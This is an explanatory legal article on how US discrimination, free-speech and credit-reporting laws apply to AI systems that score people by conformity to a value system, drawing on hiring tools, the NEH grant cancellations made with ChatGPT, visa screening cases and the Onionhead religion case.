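# Legal limits on AI systems that rank people by conformity to a value system

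## How an AI values score works and which laws can reach it

A values score is a number, grade or yes/no label that records how closely a person, or a piece of that person's work, matches a stated set of values. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made these scores easy to produce, because they can grade an essay or several years of social-media posts against almost any description written in ordinary words. That description might be a firm's list of workplace virtues, a diversity commitment, a patriotic pledge or a church's statement of faith. American law treats these very differently, even though the software runs the same way on each. No single federal statute deals with values scores as such, so anyone judging one has to work out which of several older laws applies. Those laws apply to the user, meaning the employer, agency, bank or other body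 that acts on the score, and to the vendor, the company that builds or sells the scoring system.

Vendors openly sell these scores for hiring. *Value-Based Candidate Screening with AI Interviews* describes Sapia.ai's service, in which the company agrees on the desired traits and values with the employer before the job is advertised, and its software then interviews, scores and ranks every applicant. *AI Cultural Fit Score in Candidate Screening* describes a MangoApps recruiting tool that shows a cultural-fit score beside scores for skills and experience, so that a manager can decide whom to interview first. With Hirevire's *AI Scorecards*, an employer chooses and weights the factors that matter, including culture fit, and the software automatically scores each new application. A competitor, VidCruiter, advises its customers against using AI for subjective judgements like culture fit. All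 of these sources are sales material, so they are good evidence of what the products are supposed to do but not of whether the scores predict anything.

In its guide *Cultural fit assessment* (2026), Sapia.ai acknowledges that "culture fit" is often shorthand for hiring people who resemble the hirer. It recommends defining the behaviour the organisation requires and grading answers against a written rubric. That is probably an improvement, but it does not keep belief out of the score.

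### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a private logistics company asks job applicants for a short essay about how they work, gathers their public social-media posts, and has a language model score each applicant from 0 to 100 against the company's values statement. The company rejects everyone who scores below 60. The statement lists five values worth up to 20 points each, including being available to the team on any day. It does not mention religion or politics.

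### From a values statement to a rejection

The process starts with somebody writing the values down. The written statement may name a belief explicitly, for example by asking for commitment to a Christian mission, to anti-racism or to traditional family life. Beliefs named this way are the easiest for an investigator to find because they are on paper.

The written values then go into a prompt, the instructions that a model receives along with the material to grade. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of how model-written résumé summaries affect hiring, includes a complete grading prompt. The model is told to act as a hiring manager and is given a job description and a summary of the applicant. It must rate competence, agency and "fit" in whole numbers from 1 to 10, without commentary. The prompt defines fit only as overall suitability for the role, considering the summary as a whole. A company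 could replace the job description with its values statement and have a working values score in an afternoon, but it would have no record of the reasons for each score.

A model also interprets a loosely worded criterion using patterns from its training. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used data from a large European freelance marketplace to estimate how much each attribute of a candidate affected a model's rating. The ratings varied with perceived gender, ethnicity and educational background. Those are not beliefs, but a model may well apply a word like "integrity" or "respect" with a religious or political bias when it scores an essay.

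How much a model can detect of a person's beliefs depends on what the user gives it. According to Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief*, the company's tool uses only the job description and an anonymised résumé, and instructs the model to disregard age and other listed traits. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov, 2025) describes a much broader pipeline, which collects a résumé, a technical assignment and answers to behavioural questions, then searches LinkedIn, GitHub, Instagram, Telegram, X and the wider web for the applicant. The pipeline looks for red flags such as deception, calls to terrorism and "toxicity". If the applicant sends a video, a model checks sampled frames for acceptable attire and for inappropriate or concerning symbols in the background.

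Filatova and colleagues write that they use public data mainly to verify claims rather than to determine the main score, but their scoring model receives the full candidate profile, including online presence. The profile could therefore include a post about abortion or a photograph from a mosque when the model grades culture fit, and the model can infer a belief that the applicant never stated in the application. It is unknown whether the video check would lower an applicant's score for a headscarf or a crucifix on the wall. The paper leaves the question of fair treatment across genders, ethnicities and backgrounds to future work. A user can also buy material about applicants from outside companies, and beliefs could be inferred from that material too.

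Removing names may not stop a model from scoring groups differently. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan, Cherubini and colleagues (2025) replaced names and cities in interview transcripts from India and the United Kingdom with placeholders and had two models rate the transcripts on four job-relevant measures. OpenAI's GPT-4o still scored the two groups differently on all four, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on all but self-promotion. The gaps came from the way people talked and favoured Western-style answers. Religious and political communities also have their own ways of talking, but the experiment did not test for them.

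Next, a formula turns the grades into one number. The one that Filatova and colleagues use is:

total = β × technical fit + (1 − β) × culture fit − risk penalty

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and β is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user sets. Suppose β is 0.7 and no applicant has a risk penalty. An applicant with 0.9 for technical fit and 0.4 for culture fit scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Another with 0.7 for technical fit and 0.9 for culture fit scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76 and ranks higher, despite a lower technical score. An auditor therefore needs the weight and the component scores, because the total alone doesn't show how much culture fit affected the ranking.

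The logistics company adds up the points for each value. Suppose an applicant earns 14 points on each of four values and mentions in her essay that she keeps the Sabbath and does not work on Saturdays. If the model gives her 3 points for availability, her total is 59 and the company rejects her. An applicant with the same record and 14 points for availability scores 70 and advances. Nobody asked about the first applicant's religion, and the model may have given it no weight, but availability served as a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that stands in for a protected trait. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, addressed this problem in its *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of Religion* (1980), which treat questions about availability before selection as tending to exclude people with certain religious practices.

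The last steps are the cut-off and the decision. Filatova and colleagues' system sends the ten highest-scoring applicants to a recruiter, who makes the final choice and may ask for the next batch. The logistics company has no such reviewer, and even a reviewer who looks only at the top of the list will not notice whom the score removed. In Filatova and colleagues' trial on 64 real applicants for a programming job, the system advanced 16 of the 21 people an experienced recruiter would have advanced and rejected 41 of the 43 the recruiter would have rejected. These figures measure agreement with one recruiter on the overall result. They do not validate the culture-fit component, and Filatova and colleagues call culture-fit evaluation "scientifically and ethically fraught".

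### What counts as discrimination

Discrimination statutes forbid basing certain decisions on listed characteristics, such as religion, race or sex, which are called protected traits. An applicant rejected for a foolish or unfair reason that no statute lists will usually have no discrimination claim.

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. If the logistics company's rubric took off ten points for any mention of church, that would be a clear case. So would the availability value, if the company had adopted it to keep Sabbath observers out. Much depends on why somebody wrote the rule, and the reason is rarely written down. Creel and Rynarzewska explain in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* that these claims depend on whether a judge or jury believes the employer's stated reason for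 the rejection.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The parties in such a case argue over statistics and business need. Even if the logistics company had chosen its availability value in good faith, because parcels move seven days a week, the Sabbath observer could still argue that the value excludes Sabbath observers and that the job does not require it.

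The federal government has turned against this second theory. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The opinion concentrates on race, but Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) points out that the same rules apply to religion, though they have seldom featured in religion cases. Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. It binds every federal agency according to National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026), but only the EEOC according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Both agree that it is not a court ruling, and Creel and Rynarzewska stress that a federal retreat from enforcement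 does not affect private lawsuits.

Viewpoint discrimination is government action that penalises speech or association because of the opinion expressed. The rule against it comes from the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a counsellor's challenge to Colorado's restrictions on conversion therapy, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that viewpoint discrimination is an "egregious form" of regulating speech, from which governments must nearly always abstain. A city that scored applicants for arts grants and marked them down for posts supporting or opposing immigration would conflict with that rule. Using a model to make the judgement would not avoid the rule, since a federal judge in May 2026 refused to let the government blame ChatGPT for cancelled humanities grants.

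The rule does not apply to a private company because the First Amendment restrains only government. The leading recent case is *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A private nonprofit that ran Manhattan's public-access television channels suspended two producers, who said it did so because of the content of their film. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* reports the Supreme Court's holding that the free-speech guarantee prohibits only governmental abridgment of speech. The Court also held that the nonprofit was not a governmental actor. Amy Howe notes in her account of the ruling that private bodies can be liable when they act on the government's behalf or do something that government would normally do, though the Court reads the latter category narrowly. So the logistics company could mark down every applicant who posted in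 favour of one party without violating the First Amendment. It might still violate a state law that protects political activity, and federal employment law would also apply if the posts were religious.

### Four questions that select the law

The same score can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another, so it saves time to establish four facts before arguing about fairness: whether the score's user is public or private, what that user is deciding, which belief lowers the score, and where the data came from.

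The legal meaning of religion is wider than the everyday one. Under the EEOC's guidelines, religious practices include moral or ethical beliefs about right and wrong that a person sincerely holds with the strength of traditional religious views, even if no religious group shares them. This standard comes from two Supreme Court cases about conscientious objectors to military service. An applicant who loses points for pacifism under a value like "supports our defence customers" may therefore have a religious discrimination claim without belonging to any church. Federal employment law does not protect ordinary political opinion in this way.

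Some laws regulate the information compiled about a person, regardless of what is decided with it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer report is third-party information about a person's character or similar traits that is used to decide eligibility for employment, credit or insurance. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a pending suit against the software firm Eightfold concerns whether the Act covers AI hiring scores.

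| Question | The logistics company | Law that follows | A different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the user public or private? | Private | Civil rights statutes, but not the First Amendment | A public agency must also obey the First Amendment |
| What is the user deciding? | Whom to hire | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (the main federal job-discrimination statute) and state employment law | For a loan, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act; for a tenancy, the Fair Housing Act |
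| Which belief lowers the score? | Sabbath observance, through the availability value | Religion is a protected trait, and the employer may owe an accommodation (a change to a work rule that lets someone follow a religious practice) | For political opinion, only some state and local laws |
| Where did the data come from? | Applicants' essays and public posts | The Fair Credit Reporting Act, if a vendor gathered the posts and supplied a report | For purchased data, also consumer-protection and state privacy law |

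A single rejection can raise claims under two or three of these laws at once, and the software vendor may also be a defendant. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court has let applicants proceed against the vendor as the employers' agent. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) similarly treats anyone who screens applicants on an employer's behalf, with or without software, as that employer's agent and as an employer too. The rules also list measuring "cultural fit" among the tasks of an automated-decision system, so a vendor of values scores would have difficulty arguing that its product falls outside them.

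## Screening by government agencies

Public agencies must obey the First Amendment when they act on a values score, and the fullest court ruling on what that means for AI concerns humanities grants. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two officials had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to end. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several writers sued. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled that the terminations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that the officials had no legal authority to make them (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

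The officials were ranking projects, not people, so the ruling does not automatically apply to job applicants or visa holders, although much of it does apply to them. The record also shows in unusual detail how an agency came to act on a model's labels.

### How the officials used ChatGPT

In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the connection of each grant made since January 2021 with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. They passed the list to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending. Neither man had worked in government or grant-making before joining the administration.

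For each grant that staff had marked "not applicable," Fox gave ChatGPT the short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no first, then explain the answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

ChatGPT labelled a whaling museum's new pavilion as DEI because the museum had promised an "inclusive" experience. It gave the same label to an edition of the surviving laws of classical Rome, the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the digitising of old Boston Pops broadcasts. Many other flagged projects did concern minorities, such as a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. Two of the answers come close to a controlled comparison. One project would have held discussions about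 the wartime service of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT labelled it as DEI. Another would have held discussions of war literature for veterans and serving troops, with separate forums for other West Texans. ChatGPT did not label that one as DEI, explaining that the project "focuses on veterans".

Fox pasted these answers into the spreadsheets he used to draw up the list of cancellations. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He asked Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent the notices under McDonald's name.

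McMahon found that the officials had flagged 1,057 grants as DEI and ended them for that reason alone. Their final list merged the staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers, so 1,057 is not the number of times ChatGPT answered yes.

### Why the government could not blame ChatGPT

The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used it only to bring out the context of each grant. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it.

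Proper human review probably would not have made the agency's screening lawful. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about the Holocaust documentary, and McMahon counted that against the government because the criterion itself was unlawful and a careful reviewer would only have applied it more consistently. Review helps when an agency's criterion is lawful and the model has misapplied it.

An agency that buys a finished score from a vendor has a slightly better argument, since it did not write the prompt. But McMahon also said more broadly that once the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of an official action, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes. That would cover a purchased score too. A district court's ruling does not bind other judges, so they may disagree.

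The government's lawyers also said the court would have to examine each grant to see whether ChatGPT had correctly labelled it as DEI. McMahon answered that the label had triggered the cancellation whether or not it was right. She relied on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which the Supreme Court let a police officer sue over a demotion even though his superiors had wrongly thought he was supporting a candidate for mayor. People whom a model has wrongly labelled as supporters of a cause therefore have to prove that the agency acted on the label, but not whether they hold the belief.

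### When the government may choose what to fund

The government's stronger argument was that it does not have to pay for speech it dislikes. The Supreme Court has accepted versions of this argument, and three of its decisions establish how far an agency can rely on it.

Congress had barred the use of federal family planning money in programmes where abortion was a method of family planning. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld regulations that carried out this restriction, because the government was defining what its own programme paid for.

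In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that required the arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when awarding grants. It warned that it would view a case differently if the agency used such criteria to penalise particular viewpoints. *Finley* is the best precedent for an agency that wants to include values in a score, but the law in that case only required officials to consider decency. An agency that used a model to convert decency into points, and funded nobody below a cut-off, would be making decency a requirement, which is harder to defend.

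*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) dealt with grants to fight HIV/AIDS abroad. Congress could forbid recipients to spend the money on promoting prostitution, but the Supreme Court held that it could not make them adopt a policy of opposing prostitution, because that requirement extended beyond the programme to the recipients' own stated beliefs. A system that gives applicants points for having endorsed the agency's position comes very close to the condition the Court struck down.

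McMahon first concluded that the speech funded by NEH grants was private. She considered the programme's history, who the public would think was speaking, and how much control the government had over the content. Congress had created NEH to encourage free inquiry, and the agency's terms require grantees to state that their views are not necessarily NEH's.

McMahon then distinguished *Rust*. Congress had told NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, and had never told it to avoid DEI. DOGE was also cancelling grants that NEH had already made, using criteria it invented afterwards. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. An agency that announces a programme on the American Revolution and has a model sort the applications by topic is therefore in a much stronger position than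 DOGE was.

The distinction between a topic and a viewpoint may be the weakest part of the ruling. McMahon treated DEI as a viewpoint, namely that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. But asking whether a project relates "at all" to DEI would also flag a book attacking DEI, so the government could argue on appeal that it had dropped a subject and not an opinion. That argument is harder to make because DOGE publicly announced that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", which sounds much more like an opinion.

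In a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", the officials had also singled out awards because they were made under the previous administration. McMahon held that this was discrimination by political association. The officials used the date of an award as a proxy for its recipient's politics, which did not require a language model.

Other courts may not follow her. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that appeal judges questioned whether cuts to an Illinois nonprofit's education grants were viewpoint discrimination. Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings* reports that, in a suit by University of California researchers, the Justice Department argued that the First Amendment does not apply to competitively awarded grants. If accepted, that argument would remove the constitutional limit on almost every programme in which an agency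 might want to rank applicants. It is also hard to reconcile with the warning in *Finley*, which was itself about competitive grants.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, has two relevant cases. One concerns the arts endowment's restrictions on "gender ideology". The National Coalition Against Censorship's *Clear as Mud* (2026) criticises the restrictions and announces a brief supporting the challengers. The other case is Harvard's dispute over nearly $2.7 billion in research funding. A Justice Department lawyer told the judges that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government, could decide the case. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) describes the panel as sceptical.

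The choice of court matters to grantees seeking payment. McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices, but her injunction does not require it to pay the grants immediately.

### Equal protection, authority and the appeal

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to give people equal protection of the laws. When officials classify people by race or religion, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its measure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Before using ChatGPT, Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay". Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* notes that he ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual". ChatGPT's reasons often consisted of little more than the group that a project was about. Under questioning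 by a lawyer, Fox said that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT's idea of DEI from discriminating by race.

The government replied that it had not classified anyone by a protected trait, so the court should ask only whether the cancellations had a rational basis. McMahon found that the evidence flatly contradicted this claim and said the terminations would fail even that easier test. The government's point still has some merit, because the labels described a project's subject rather than who would receive the money, and a scholar of any race can write about Black history. An appeals court could draw that distinction without accepting the rest of the government's case.

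The court's remaining holding was that the terminations were *ultra vires*, or beyond the legal powers of Fox and Cavanaugh, who had made the decisions. Congress gave power over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, acting with the advice of a council, and gave DOGE none. This holding does not involve AI, so an appeals court could affirm on this ground alone and leave the questions about ChatGPT undecided.

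NEH had begun restoring the grants by June 2026, according to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, is now considering the case, and the Constitutional Accountability Center says equal protection is at issue.

The plaintiffs nearly missed the evidence about ChatGPT because the 27 documents the government first produced as its record of the decision didn't mention keyword searches or AI. After the court ordered a fuller search in December 2025, the government produced about 3,700 more documents. Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* recounts the dispute, including testimony that McDonald had set messages on the Signal app to delete themselves. McMahon declined to impose sanctions for lost messages because the plaintiffs had not shown harm to their case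 or an intent to hide evidence. An applicant who suspects a public agency of using a values score has good reason to ask early for the prompts and outputs, because the official file may not mention them.

### From projects to people

The "chosen instrument" reasoning applies unchanged to people because it depends on who chose the tool and acted on its output, not on whether the tool graded a grant description or an applicant's essay.

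The free-speech rule behind the NEH ruling comes from a case about a person, *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). A teacher at a public college in Texas said it had not renewed his contract because he criticised its governing board. The Supreme Court held that the government may refuse someone a benefit for many reasons, but not for exercising free speech, even if the person had no right to the benefit. An equal protection claim should also be easier to argue when a score results from the applicant's own race or religion than when it results from the subject of a book.

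The holding on legal authority will rarely apply to hiring, because a personnel office normally has the power to hire. Applicants will also find it harder to prove their case. Fox's spreadsheets had a column headed "Yes / No DEI?", but a score of 58 for "alignment with our values" doesn't show whether an opinion lowered it. An applicant would need the rubric and the points for each item to show that she was rejected for an opinion.

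### Public jobs

In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government generally may not fire people for their party allegiance. The case arose after a newly elected Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, dismissed Republican employees. *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) extended the rule to hiring and promotion. The rule would therefore apply to a county bus department that scored driver applicants' essays and posts against a values statement and deducted points for supporting the wrong party.

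*Elrod* made an exception for policymaking posts, since voters who elect a new government expect it to change policy. Under *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), which refined the exception, the government must show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the particular job effectively. A county executive could meet this test for a speechwriter or a chief of staff. The Court found in *Branti* that an assistant public defender did not qualify, because the job is to represent individual clients and not to advance a party's programme. Because an agency must justify the exception for each job, it cannot use the exception to defend a single loyalty score applied to its whole workforce.

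Courts apply a looser test, from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), to opinions on public issues than to party membership. They weigh an employee's interest in speaking on matters of public concern against the employer's interest in running an effective service. This gives an agency its best argument for looking at posts. A police force could say that an officer who has publicly expressed contempt for an ethnic group will lose the trust of the people he polices. But the argument depends on what the officer said and what the job involves. A single alignment score includes neither, so an agency that keeps only the score may be unable to make this argument.

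These rules apply equally to values tests from the left and the right. Many public universities have asked applicants for faculty posts to write a diversity statement on their contribution to diversity, equity and inclusion. The universities' best argument is that professors teach students of every background and that a statement shows whether an applicant does it well. This argument supports a rubric that rewards evidence, such as a record of helping struggling students to pass. It is much weaker support for a rubric like one used at the University of California, Berkeley, which gave low marks to applicants who said they would ignore students' differing backgrounds and treat everyone the same. Under such a rubric, an applicant could lose a job for stating a widely held opinion about fairness.

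The psychologist John Haltigan challenged the requirement at the University of California, Santa Cruz, but a federal judge dismissed his suit for lack of standing because he had not applied for the job. The University of California stopped requiring the statements in March 2025, so it is no longer an obvious test case.

Under its May 2025 hiring plan, the Trump administration added an essay question asking applicants for a wide range of federal jobs how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. The question invited them to name one or two that were significant to them. Unions sued, calling it a loyalty test. The government's best answer is that civil servants have to carry out an elected president's lawful policies whether or not they agree with them, so it is fair to ask applicants how they would do that.

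The argument supports asking applicants how they would implement orders, but it is a poor reason to ask which orders matter to them personally, particularly when they want to be nurses or accountants. Scoring the answers with a model would make this problem worse unless the rubric separated practical competence from enthusiasm. A model could easily score warm praise for an order above a dry but workable plan for carrying it out, and the agency would then be hiring on political belief even though no one had decided to.

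### Belief conditions for adoptive parents

Oregon requires people who want to adopt a child from state care to respect, accept and support the child's sexual orientation and gender identity, among other characteristics. The state rejected Jessica Bates's application after she said her Christian faith would not let her use a child's preferred pronouns or take a child for hormone treatment. In *Bates v. Pakseresht* (2025), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that applying the policy to her probably violated her rights to free speech and free exercise of religion.

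Oregon has a stronger case for choosing among beliefs than most agencies do, because the children are in its custody, some will be gay or transgender, and a parent's attitudes can do a child lasting harm. But the state barred Bates from adopting any child, including one for whom sexual orientation or gender identity might never become an issue. The panel's majority thought Oregon could protect children by narrower means, such as matching them with parents more carefully.

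A model that graded every applicant's interview for acceptance of gender identity would reproduce the blanket exclusion that caused Oregon legal trouble. An agency needs much more information than a general score contains to match a particular child with a particular home. A conservative state that graded prospective parents on their support for traditional marriage would have the same problem.

### Visas and deportation

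The government has the most discretion over noncitizens. In cases about them, it is important to distinguish what courts have found from what plaintiffs allege about AI.

*AAUP v. Rubio* has gone the furthest of the legal challenges. The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued over the arrest and attempted deportation of students and scholars who had supported Palestinians. After a trial in Boston, Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free-speech rights as citizens. He found that senior officials had deliberately used deportation powers to frighten others into silence. In January 2026 he ordered that, for the associations' noncitizen members, courts presume an adverse change in immigration status is retaliation unless the government shows otherwise. The government has appealed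 to the First Circuit.

The trial evidence mostly concerned research done by people. A team of Homeland Security analysts worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a private website that profiles critics of Israel, and wrote reports on between 100 and 200 people. The ruling did not depend on any finding that AI had chosen the targets. The ruling is still useful to someone challenging an AI system, because the same violation could occur if a model did the analysts' reading.

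AI is central to the allegations in *UAW v. State Department*, which three unions, including the United Auto Workers, filed in October 2025. The unions allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search the social-media posts of noncitizens who are lawfully in the country for opinions it dislikes, and that union members have stopped posting or deleted earlier posts as a result. Axios had reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas. Neither the complaint nor the Axios report establishes what instructions the software receives or how often officials act on its output, which are the facts that decided the NEH case.

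In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, the coalition challenges the use of immigration powers against noncitizens because they study online misinformation or work on social media moderation. The administration regards this work as censorship of Americans. An agency could enforce such a policy just by searching job titles. AI would make it cheaper to apply the policy to every applicant, but the legal dispute is over the policy and would be much the same without AI.

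In all these cases the government can rely on old decisions in its favour. The Supreme Court allowed the deportation of former Communist Party members in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952). In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) it refused to question the government's stated reason for keeping out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak, so long as the reason was legitimate on its face and given in good faith. In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999) it held that people in the country unlawfully generally cannot resist deportation by arguing that the government singled them out for their politics.

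A person's location therefore makes a large difference to their legal claim. If a consulate refuses a foreign researcher a visa because of how a model classified her posts, she has little prospect of a remedy, and an American university that invited her would have to overcome *Mandel*. A student already lawfully in Boston has a much better claim under Young's ruling, at least unless it is overturned on appeal.

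## When a private employer's values test is religious discrimination

The First Amendment does not restrain private companies, so an applicant who thinks she was rejected because of a values score will usually turn to Title VII. It bars employers with at least 15 employees from refusing to hire someone because of religion. They also may not "limit, segregate, or classify" applicants by religion in ways that tend to deprive them of work, and a ranked list is a kind of classification.

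### Which beliefs count as religion

Title VII defines religion as "all aspects of religious observance and practice, as well as belief", but doesn't say what makes a belief religious. To decide that, the EEOC uses its rule on sincere moral beliefs, which comes from two Supreme Court cases about conscientious objectors. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Court ruled for an objector who would not say whether God existed, because his opposition to war occupied the place in his life that God occupies in a believer's. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), as ReligiousLiberty.TV recounts, the Court exempted a man who had described his objection as philosophical and ethical rather than religious.

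The most detailed official account is the EEOC's *Compliance Manual on Religious Discrimination* (2021). Under the manual, a belief can be religious even if everyone else finds it illogical. In one example, an employee follows an ancient Egyptian faith in a group of fewer than ten people and believes it is a sin to cover his tattoos honouring the sun god Ra. His belief can qualify as religious, but a colleague's refusal to cover a tattoo of her favourite band is only a personal preference, however passionately she feels about the music. The manual also covers people with no religion.

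The EEOC does not appear to have withdrawn the manual. In July 2026 it was still on the agency's website, with a notice that a later Supreme Court decision had made its treatment of accommodation out of date. The manual is separate from the agency's 2024 guidance on workplace harassment, which the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to rescind in January 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC votes to rescind harassment guidance document* (2026). The manual does not have the force of law, though much of it summarises court decisions.

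A political view is protected if it belongs to a comprehensive religious belief system, unlike ordinary political opinion. Whether opposition to abortion or war is religious therefore depends on why the person holds it. Conduct also depends on the reason behind it. A Seventh-day Adventist who avoids meat because of scripture is practising her religion, unlike a colleague who avoids it for the climate. If an essay mentions only the diet, neither a model nor an auditor could tell whether the diet is religious.

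Two cases about white supremacists show that whether a belief counts as religious depends little on its content. In *Slater v. King Soopers* (1992), a federal court in Colorado dismissed a religious discrimination claim by a member of the Ku Klux Klan because it regarded the Klan as political and social. In *Peterson v. Wilmur Communications* (2002), a federal court in Wisconsin accepted the creed of the World Church of the Creator as a religion and ruled for a member whose employer had demoted him after a newspaper wrote about him. The two men held similar views on race, but the World Church had scriptures, ministers and a moral code that covered all of a follower's life.

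Courts also use different tests for whether a belief system is religious. Many look for three features: a concern with ultimate questions, a comprehensive system of belief, and outward signs such as clergy or ceremonies. Nadel and Trachman explain in *Company Practices "Onionhead"* that the Second Circuit considers this too narrow and asks instead whether a belief is sincere and is religious in the believer's own scheme of things. That court has still refused to treat an Earth Day celebration as religious, although it included prayers to the Earth, but it found Alcoholics Anonymous religious enough that a court could not make a man on probation attend. Those were constitutional cases, but judges borrow from them when they apply Title VII.

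The Ninth Circuit has recently become stricter about religious objections. An Oregon hospital fired an employee named Detwiler in December 2021 after she objected on religious grounds to nasal swab tests for COVID-19. WORLD's *Federal judges move to limit religious exemptions* reports that she had proposed weekly saliva tests and that the hospital had offered her a different role. A panel majority upheld the dismissal of her suit, and in April 2026 the court declined to rehear it, over two dissents (*Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center*, 2026). One dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, criticises the majority for requiring claimants to show a "clear nexus" between their religion and their objection. In August the Ninth Circuit (2026) refused to treat a later objection differently from Detwiler's for drawing more on the Bible and less on prayer, because judges would then be deciding which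 routes to a religious conviction are more legitimate. An applicant in the western states who objects to one of a company's values should therefore explain how the objection follows from her faith.

### Onionhead

An employer's value system can also be a religion, in which case employees who do not share it have a claim. The leading example is the EEOC's suit against United Health Programs of America, a New York seller of discount medical plans, and its parent, Cost Containment Group. Matsumoto (2020) describes the trial evidence at length in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. United Health Programs of America, Inc*.

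In 2007 the chief executive, Robert Hodes, hired his aunt, Denali Jordan. She had created a programme for children called Onionhead, with cards, pins and a cartoon onion, and she adapted it for the office. Employees understood that she had influence over hiring, discipline and firing. At workshops in a dim room, they read passages aloud, answered questions about their private lives, held hands while Jordan prayed, and told one another "I love you". They had to wear Onionhead pins. Jordan forbade overhead lighting, saying that demons came through it. She told one employee, Karen Josey, to leave her husband. After the company fired Josey, Jordan told her that "these are the consequences" of not listening.

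The company said Onionhead was a tool for resolving conflicts between colleagues. In 2016 Matsumoto held that it was a religion under Title VII. She relied on Jordan's emails about God, demons and miracles, on workshop materials that traced their "keys and codes" to a divine plan, and on instructions to employees to pray. She held only that a reasonable jury could find that the company sincerely believed in Onionhead, because it had invited Jordan in and paid for the programme. Nadel and Trachman point out that she did not make that finding herself.

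Lawyers call this kind of claim reverse religious discrimination, because the religion at issue is the employer's. Constangy's *The "Onionhead" case* notes that the people the EEOC represented were Catholics, Lutherans and people of no religion. They did not have to show that Onionhead conflicted with a faith of their own.

In April 2018 a jury found that all nine employees who complained of a hostile work environment had suffered one. The EEOC (2018) announced awards of $5.1 million, but the judgment came to about $1.8 million because Title VII caps damages by the size of the employer. The cap is $50,000 a person for an employer of this size and $300,000 for the largest. Most of the judgment was for three employees who had also sued under New York law.

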